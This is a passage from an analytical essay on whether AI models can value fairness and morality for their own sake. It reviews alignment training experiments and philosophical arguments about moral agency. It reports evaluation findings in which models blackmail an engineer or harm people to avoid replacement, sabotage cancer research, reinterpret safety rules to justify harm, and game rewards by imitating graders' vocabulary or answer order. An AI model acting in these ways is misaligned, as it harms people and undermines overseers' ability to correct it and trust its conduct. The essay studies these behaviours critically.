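| Assistant advises a user | 3 million | about 1% |

The model trained on the advice applied it to its own dilemmas as well as users', and when using software tools as well as in conversation. It also did best on a broader set of tests. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios close to the blackmail test. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training on scenarios close to a test can therefore make the test a poor guide to how the model behaves in other situations.

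The answers in these comparisons differed in more than whether they gave reasons. For the advice examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit a section of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. When the researchers left out this step, the rate of unethical actions was 19%. Rewriting may have improved the reasons, but it could also have changed the advice, the tone or the level of detail. "Reasons" here means the explanations in the answers, because the examples contained no private reasoning.

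A good control would keep the actions and answer lengths the same and vary only the kind of reason. In one set of answers, the assistant would decline to blackmail the engineer because blackmail wrongs him, and in the other because someone would probably find out. If the moral content of the reasons matters, only training on the first set should make the model behave well in a new scenario where nobody could find out.

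There is also evidence that part of the improvement comes from imitating a character. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another name. If the model cared about the research for its own sake, the name shouldn't matter. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned about AIs from science fiction. They trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. None of this material was written about the blackmail test, but the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

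Even after such training, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. The researchers take this to mean that the models haven't fully adopted Claude's character. Repeating the test with different names after each kind of training would show whether giving reasons in training makes good conduct depend less on the name used.

### Same examples, different values

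Training a model on the reasons for actions may carry over to new cases better than training it on actions alone, because the same actions can fit too many explanations. Li, Wichers and colleagues demonstrated this in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), using cheese as an example. They work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, but the models they tested came from other companies.

Researchers trained two copies of a Llama model on documents explaining why it prefers certain cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. In one set, the reason was that good things should be affordable. In the other, it was a preference for things associated with American culture. The researchers call this stage midtraining because it comes between a model's original training and its fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. When asked about other subjects, the first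 copy favoured cheaper art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

The copies learned different preferences from the same examples because they had learned different reasons for them. The documents alone had a weaker effect than the documents and conversations together. This fits the experiment in which documents about consequentialism changed what models learned from cheating.

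We can't conclude that the first copy values affordability for its own sake. It may have learned to act as the assistant the documents describe, or to predict what a developer who wrote such documents would want. Researchers could tell it that cream cheese now costs five times as much as Brie. A model concerned with affordability should switch to Brie, while one that had only learned which cheeses to recommend should not. To test for imitation, researchers could attribute the preference for affordable things to a different assistant and see whether the model still adopts it after the same fine-tuning.

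Li and colleagues also tried the method on scenarios in which an AI agent could harm people to avoid replacement. The documents explained why fear of replacement can distort judgement and why good ends don't justify every means. Training on these documents, combined with ordinary fine-tuning, cut the misalignment rate from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Without the documents, fine-tuning on examples that included reasoning cut the rates only to 48% and 14%. With much more fine-tuning data, however, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents.

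The researchers then trained models on five rules without explanations, and the models sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time, compared with 12% when the researchers added more detailed rules and 2% when they explained the values behind the original five. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. Explanations can help a model understand what a rule is for, but they can also help it predict what the rule's author would approve of, so these results don't show whether the models came to hold the values or only got better at predicting approval.

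Researchers disagree about how long the effects of such documents last. Jose and Stastny cite work at OpenAI in which the effects often faded with further training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects of their documents survived reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas the later training in Jose and Stastny's experiment rewarded cheating. Anthropic's researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack its rewards if training encouraged it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which adapted midtraining for its own Gemini 3 Flash, reports that the fine-tuning on conversations effectively made traits hold in unfamiliar situations. How much documents add may therefore depend on what training follows them.

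### Training on a moral theory

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to decide as a utilitarian, a deontologist or a virtue ethicist would. (Virtue ethics asks what kind of person one should be.) Each dilemma had two options, and Claude Sonnet 4 had judged which one each theory favoured. An and Du trained a separate copy of the model for each theory on 119 dilemmas where the theories disagreed, then tested each copy on 50 new ones with a prompt that didn't mention any theory.

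Their score compares how well a model's choices fit each theory, and the scores for the three theories add up to 1:

| Theory | Before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontological | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

The utilitarian and deontological copies carried over some of what they had learned to new dilemmas, which most of Tennant and colleagues' models failed to do in new games. But the scores exaggerate how much carried over. The researchers pass the raw rates of agreement through a formula that magnifies differences. With one plausible setting, a model whose choices fit utilitarianism 80% of the time and each of the other theories 50% of the time would score 0.91. The researchers also picked the best point in training using results on the test dilemmas, which biases the best scores upward. The deontological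 score fell after its peak.

An and Du think training on virtue ethics failed because the model already leaned toward it. This can't be the whole explanation, since a score of 0.586 left plenty of room to improve. What a good person would do may depend on details that two options and a label don't capture, but one experiment per theory isn't enough to tell.

It is unclear what the successful copies learned, because the reward scores vocabulary as well as choices. A copy gets 3 points for choosing the option that the theory favours and loses 1 for choosing the other. Each word it uses from a list associated with the theory adds 0.3, up to a limit of 2. A right choice can therefore earn up to 5, two-fifths of it for vocabulary, and a wrong choice can still earn 1. The limit stops words from outweighing the choice, but a model can learn to sound utilitarian without understanding why results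 matter.

The choices may also depend on the order of the options. In one dilemma, the first option is to spare a wounded enemy soldier who will soon be able to fight again, and the second, labelled as the utilitarian choice, is to kill him. Across the evaluation dilemmas, the second option is labelled as the utilitarian choice 41% of the time and as the deontological choice only 25% of the time, so where the two theories disagree, the second option is more often the utilitarian one. Unless the researchers shuffled the order, a copy could raise its utilitarian score just by choosing the second option more often, much as Tennant and colleagues' models learned to choose "action2".

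Researchers could test for this by reversing the options, but they would learn more by changing the facts. If the war had ended and the soldier would never fight again, a utilitarian would have no reason to kill him, but a model that had learned to pick the harsher option would still choose to. A model that spared him might only be predicting what a utilitarian grader would approve of. To find out, researchers would have to convince the model that graders now reward a different moral theory, then see whether it still judges actions by their consequences.

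## Does valuing something for its own sake require understanding or feeling?

Suppose a language model passes every test so far. When it divides ten units, it offers five to a responder who did none of the work and ten to a responder who did all of it. It does so regardless of what it thinks graders want or what name the prompt gives it, even when it believes nobody will find out. This would be strong evidence that fairness guides its choices, but some philosophers would still deny that the model values fairness. They think it can't understand what unfair treatment is like for the person treated unfairly, or that nothing can matter to it because it has no feelings.

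### The honest shopkeeper

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone, even a child, the same price. He does the right thing, but only because honesty is good for business. Kant concludes that the shopkeeper's honesty has no moral worth, which is roughly the credit an agent deserves for doing what is right. A reward-seeking proposer is in the same position. The proposer's even split is as fair as anyone else's, but the proposer offers it for the sake of the reward.

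Kant thought that an act has moral worth only if the agent acts from duty, and he denied it even to people who help others because they enjoy making them happy. Nomy Arpaly, who co-developed the reward theory of desire, and Julia Markovits require less. They think an act has moral worth if the agent does it for the reasons that make it right. In Arpaly's best-known example, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes he is doing wrong. She thinks Huck deserves credit because he has come to see Jim as a person and is responding to that, even though he couldn't say that this makes his act right.

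This standard is harder for the egalitarian proposer to meet than it looks. If five is the right offer because neither party did anything to earn the units, then a proposer that cares only about the gap between the shares gets the right answer partly by luck, since it would still offer five if the responder had produced everything. A proposer that offers five because nobody did any work is responding to what makes the offer right. However, someone who thinks equality is valuable in itself would give the egalitarian full credit, so we can't decide whether an agent acts for the right reasons without taking a view on what those reasons are.

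Markovits adds that moral worth depends on the agent's actual reasons, not on what it would have done in other circumstances. In her example, a fanatical dog-lover risks his life to rescue a stranger, though he wouldn't have done so if his dog had needed rescuing at the same time. His act still has moral worth. Similarly, a model that would abandon fairness for a large enough reward might deserve credit for a fair split that it makes for the right reason. We can get evidence of a model's reasons by changing its beliefs about the grader, but an act can have moral worth even if the agent would fail such a test.

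### Caring about people or about doing what is right

An agent could also care about morality in the wrong way. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argues that good people care directly about things such as honesty, their friends' welfare and people getting what they deserve. He contrasts them with someone whose only basic concern is to do what is right, and who cares about honesty or friends only because rightness requires it, a motive he calls a fetish.

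Suppose two proposers each give all ten units to the responder who produced them. The first does it because the responder did the work. The second wants to do what is right and has concluded that this means giving her everything. Smith would say that the second proposer cares about rightness, and only derivatively about her.

Critics reply that a concern with doing what is right can be admirable, especially when other concerns fail. If an exhausted nurse no longer cares about a rude patient, her wish to do the right thing may be all that keeps her gentle. This concern can also help an agent with mistaken values. A proposer that cares only about equal shares has no reason to change its offer when it learns who did the work, but one that wants to be fair does. This matters for machines because training is likely to give them some mistaken ideas about what fairness requires.

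But this won't help a machine that has learned to think that a fair split is whatever the grader approves. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* defines moral judgements as being about what is right or good "in a non-reductive sense", meaning roughly that "right" isn't shorthand for some other fact, such as what people approve of. By that definition, a model that uses "fair" to mean only "approved by the grader" isn't making moral judgements, even if it sincerely wants to be fair.

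### The argument from feeling

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that an algorithm can't meet any such standard unless it can feel. In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly as a person does but has no conscious experience. Véliz asks whether a zombie could be a moral agent. It might donate to charity without feeling pleasure, or betray a friend without feeling guilt. She thinks algorithms are like zombies in some of their work, such as choosing job candidates.

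Her argument is roughly this:

1. To act for moral reasons, an agent has to value something.
2. Only an agent that can feel pleasure and pain can value anything.
3. Algorithms can't feel pleasure or pain.
4. So algorithms can't act for moral reasons.

Véliz admits that she can't prove the third line, but says she can't prove that rocks feel nothing either. Most of the argument depends on the second line, which she supports by describing how people make moral choices. When we consider hurting someone, we remember what pain is like and flinch, which helps to hold us back. We needn't have felt the same pain, since someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour. A robot might carry a person's heavy shopping, but on her view it is only following an instruction, and the person's aching arms give it no reason to help. She thinks its "values" are just items on a list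 with numbers attached.

The view that an agent must have feelings to value something for its own sake combines two claims. The first is that an agent that has never felt pain can't really understand why hurting people matters. The second is that, even if it understood, it wouldn't care.

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) answers the first claim by distinguishing what pain feels like from everything else there is to know about it. An agent that had never felt pain could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Similarly, a blind person can have the concept of red, and can learn that people find blue calming. Semler thinks knowing these things about pain is enough for the agent to know its obligations and carry them out.

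Semler also borrows a list of abilities that the philosopher Alison Hills connects with understanding why something is so, including following someone else's explanation, giving one in your own words, and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. For example, a model that understands why the responder should get all ten units should be able to work out what to do if she produced only eight. None of these abilities obviously requires feeling. An agent without feelings would miss something that most people know, but it isn't clear why that would prevent it from acting for the right reasons.

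The second claim is harder to answer. Semler points out that we often want things without feeling anything. In one example, Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, and wants to write so that she can share what she knows. She can have both desires without feeling anything. But Thea is a person who can feel, and Véliz could reply that these count as desires only because they are connected with things she would enjoy or regret. The example shows that a desire needn't always come with a feeling, but it doesn't show that a being with no feelings could have desires.

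On some theories, an agent could want something without feeling anything. According to a popular account that Semler cites, a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, whether or not any feeling accompanies it. Véliz relies on Arpaly's account of moral responsibility, but the reward theory of desire that Arpaly developed with Schroeder ties wanting to a kind of learning, not to pleasure. So someone can accept Arpaly's standard for moral worth and still reject the second line of the argument.

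Psychopaths are also a problem for Véliz, who uses them as evidence that intelligence isn't enough for moral agency. They can feel pain and pleasure, so they have the experience she thinks moral understanding requires, but many seem unmoved by other people's pain. Feeling may still be necessary, but it isn't sufficient. Something else must turn knowledge of pain into concern for others, and we would need another argument to show that it can't exist without feeling.

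The disagreement partly depends on what "valuing" means. If valuing fairness means giving it weight for its own sake when deciding what to do, there is no obvious reason an agent must feel anything to do so. If it also means being upset by unfairness, then by definition an agent without feelings can't value fairness. We don't have to choose between these meanings when we talk about people, because people who give fairness weight usually also get upset by unfairness.

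### The argument from reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) offer two objections to weapons that choose their own targets. The first is that morality can't be reduced to a list of rules, so nobody can program a machine to make moral judgements. The second is that even a machine that never chose the wrong target wouldn't act for the right reasons, because it can't act for reasons at all.

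Purves and colleagues compare an autonomous weapon to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but doesn't care about the moral reasons behind them. Many people would be uneasy about sending an army of such soldiers to war, even if the soldiers made no mistakes. Purves and colleagues think this objection could be outweighed if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than human soldiers.

The first objection is weaker now that language models learn from examples, much as people do, instead of following a moral rulebook written by developers. Véliz makes a related objection that is harder to dismiss. Suppose a programmer tells a machine not to make people cry, as a substitute for not making them suffer. The machine will then avoid vaccinating children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccines, but the machine is still pursuing the substitute. A reward model trained on human approval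 has the same weakness, although no one wrote its rules. Training often produces a substitute, but that doesn't show that it must.

The second objection assumes that machines can't have the mental states involved in acting for a reason. On one account, these are a belief and a desire. On another, the agent has to take some fact as counting in favour of the act. Purves and colleagues deny that machines can meet either condition. Semler replies that the leading theories of belief don't mention feeling. For example, someone who believes that Switzerland is a country uses this belief when she packs her passport for a trip there, but there is nothing it feels like to believe it.

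The philosopher Patrick Butlin gives a more specific argument that some machines act for reasons. His *Machine learning, functions and goals* compares reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which a system learns to give the correct output for each input. Both kinds of system learn to respond to what they detect, but only the reinforcement learner is sensitive to what its outputs lead to. It uses the effects of each action on what comes next to do well over a whole episode. Butlin concludes that reinforcement learners are agents and supervised learners are not. He has also argued that a reinforcement learner that uses a model of its environment to look ahead can reasonably be said to act for reasons.

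If Butlin is right, the can-collecting robot is an agent, and a version that plans ahead might recharge for the reason that this will let it find more cans, which isn't a moral reason. To act for a moral reason, a planning proposer would have to represent something like "she did all the work", and this fact would have to count in favour of an offer without the proposer expecting anything in return. Butlin's account removes a general obstacle to machines acting for reasons, but we still have to find out which reasons a particular machine acts for.

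Semler gives an example of a machine that acts for a moral reason. It believes that helping a stranger is morally right, wants to do what is morally right, and so helps. But Smith calls this concern with doing what is right a fetish, and on Arpaly's standard it may not earn much credit either, because the stranger's need is what makes helping right. We can fix the example by having the machine believe that the stranger needs help and want the stranger to be all right. This change doesn't require the machine to be conscious, so it doesn't affect Semler's conclusion.

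### Judging agents by what they do

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders avoid these questions about the mind by defending what they call "mind-less morality" in a 2004 paper. On their view, an agent is morally accountable for any good or evil it is the source of, but it is morally responsible only if it also has the right intentional states, such as beliefs and intentions. A machine can therefore be a moral agent without being morally responsible for anything.

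Véliz objects that we can't separate moral agency from responsibility, because calling someone a moral agent implies that we can hold them responsible for what they do. She also worries that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who build and use them will escape blame. Punishing a robot would be only for show, because it has nothing to lose. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that blame could still be useful. Military robots will sometimes make mistakes, so it would help if they could recognise blame and respond appropriately.

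The worry about blame is serious for policy, but it is weak evidence about what machines are. An employee and the manager who pressured him can both be responsible for the same harm. A different problem with Floridi and Sanders's account is that it can't distinguish the shopkeeper who is dishonest at heart from an honest one, because both are the source of the same fair prices. Their definition may be useful for deciding which systems to monitor or switch off, but it doesn't settle whether an agent values fairness for its own sake.

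Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) take a middle position in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, which argues against the view that technology is always morally neutral. They say that a value ranks possible outcomes and motivates an agent to bring about the ones it ranks highest. They think an agent can embody honesty if its choices depend on an internal model of honesty. A cash machine doesn't meet this condition because, although it gives honest information about your balance, it has no representation of honesty.

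Their evidence comes from 134 text-based games in which a player chooses between written options. In one experiment, researchers gave a reinforcement learning agent an "artificial conscience" much like the one Hendrycks and colleagues had built. The agent then behaved better on 10 of 13 measures, but worse on deception, betrayal and trespassing. In another, they simply told GPT-4, then a leading model, to be a good person. It improved on every measure except deception, where it was slightly worse.

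These results show that a representation of morality can change what a system does, but not that the system values morality for its own sake, and Swoboda and Lauwaert don't claim that it does. They use James Moor's distinction between explicit ethical agents, which can reason about ethics roughly as a computer plays chess, and full ethical agents, which also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. They argue only that machines can be explicit ethical agents. Véliz denies that anything can be an explicit ethical agent without also being a full one. Their conclusion therefore depends on a view she rejects, that a value is nothing more than a ranking that guides action.

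### Do language models have moral commitments?

Valuing fairness also seems to require some consistency. If a model condemns a lie in the morning and approves of the same lie in the afternoon because someone has rephrased the question, it is hard to believe that it has any commitment to honesty. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested three small models that anyone can download. They wrote four moral dilemmas, about:

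- lying to a dying woman with dementia, who keeps forgetting that her husband is dead
- dividing money between busy and quiet libraries
- funding a hospital wing for ten dying children instead of a clinic that would save 50 adults a year
- dismissing an employee who has broken the rules but is sorry

For each dilemma, they wrote three prompts that used the language of duty, three that used the language of results and three that used the language of character. They then translated the answers into statements of formal logic, using both AI agents and human annotators, and looked for contradictions between each pair of answers in a set of three. If we add up the results for each dilemma, the number of contradictory pairs out of 12 was:

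| Language of the prompts | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Results | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Character | 0 | 2 | 1 |

In total, 19 of the 108 pairs were contradictory, or about 18%. Nokhiz and colleagues emphasise a much higher figure of 78%, but this covers only the prompts about duty in the dementia case, where seven of nine pairs were contradictory.

Even some of these seven may not be real contradictions. One prompt describes lying to the woman as violating a duty to tell the truth, and includes the question "Is this morally correct?" Another describes telling her the truth as putting a rule before the duty to protect her, and includes the same question. Because "this" refers to lying in the first prompt and to telling the truth in the second, a consistent model should answer the two questions differently.

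The translation into logic causes further problems. Llama's answer to the first prompt was that whether the choice is right depends on motives and consequences. Its answer to the second was that this depends on weighing honesty against the harm to the woman, and on the long-term consequences. Nokhiz and colleagues present these answers as an example of inconsistency because the two descriptions don't mean exactly the same thing. But a person could easily hold both views, and both answers were sympathetic to the lie. In the library case, Llama's answer described funding the smaller branches as "morally justifiable" and "morally correct", and the translation turned this into a strict obligation. Its statement elsewhere that favouring the busy branches could also be justifiable then counted as a contradiction.

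The study is therefore weak evidence about how often even these models contradict themselves, and weaker evidence about the much larger models that people now use. The paper acknowledges that four dilemmas are too few to cover moral reasoning in general, and that translating answers into logic can lose nuance. It also cites a 2024 study in which Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri and colleagues found that leading models of the time gave different answers to moral questions with the same meaning. Similarly, Anthropic found that its models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think.

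Nokhiz and colleagues argue that a model must be consistent before we can ask whether it shares our values. This seems too strong, because people can care about honesty and still judge a lie differently depending on how someone describes it. Consistency isn't enough for a commitment either. Kant's shopkeeper charges every customer the same price out of self-interest, and a lookup table that always offers five is consistent without valuing fairness.

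An agent's response when someone points out a contradiction may be more informative. Researchers could show a model two of its answers that really conflict, such as approving of the lie to the woman with dementia in one conversation and condemning it in another. If the model is committed to her welfare, it should treat the conflict as a mistake and try to resolve it by considering how the truth would affect her. If it is only trying to please the person asking, it should drop whichever answer that person seems to dislike.
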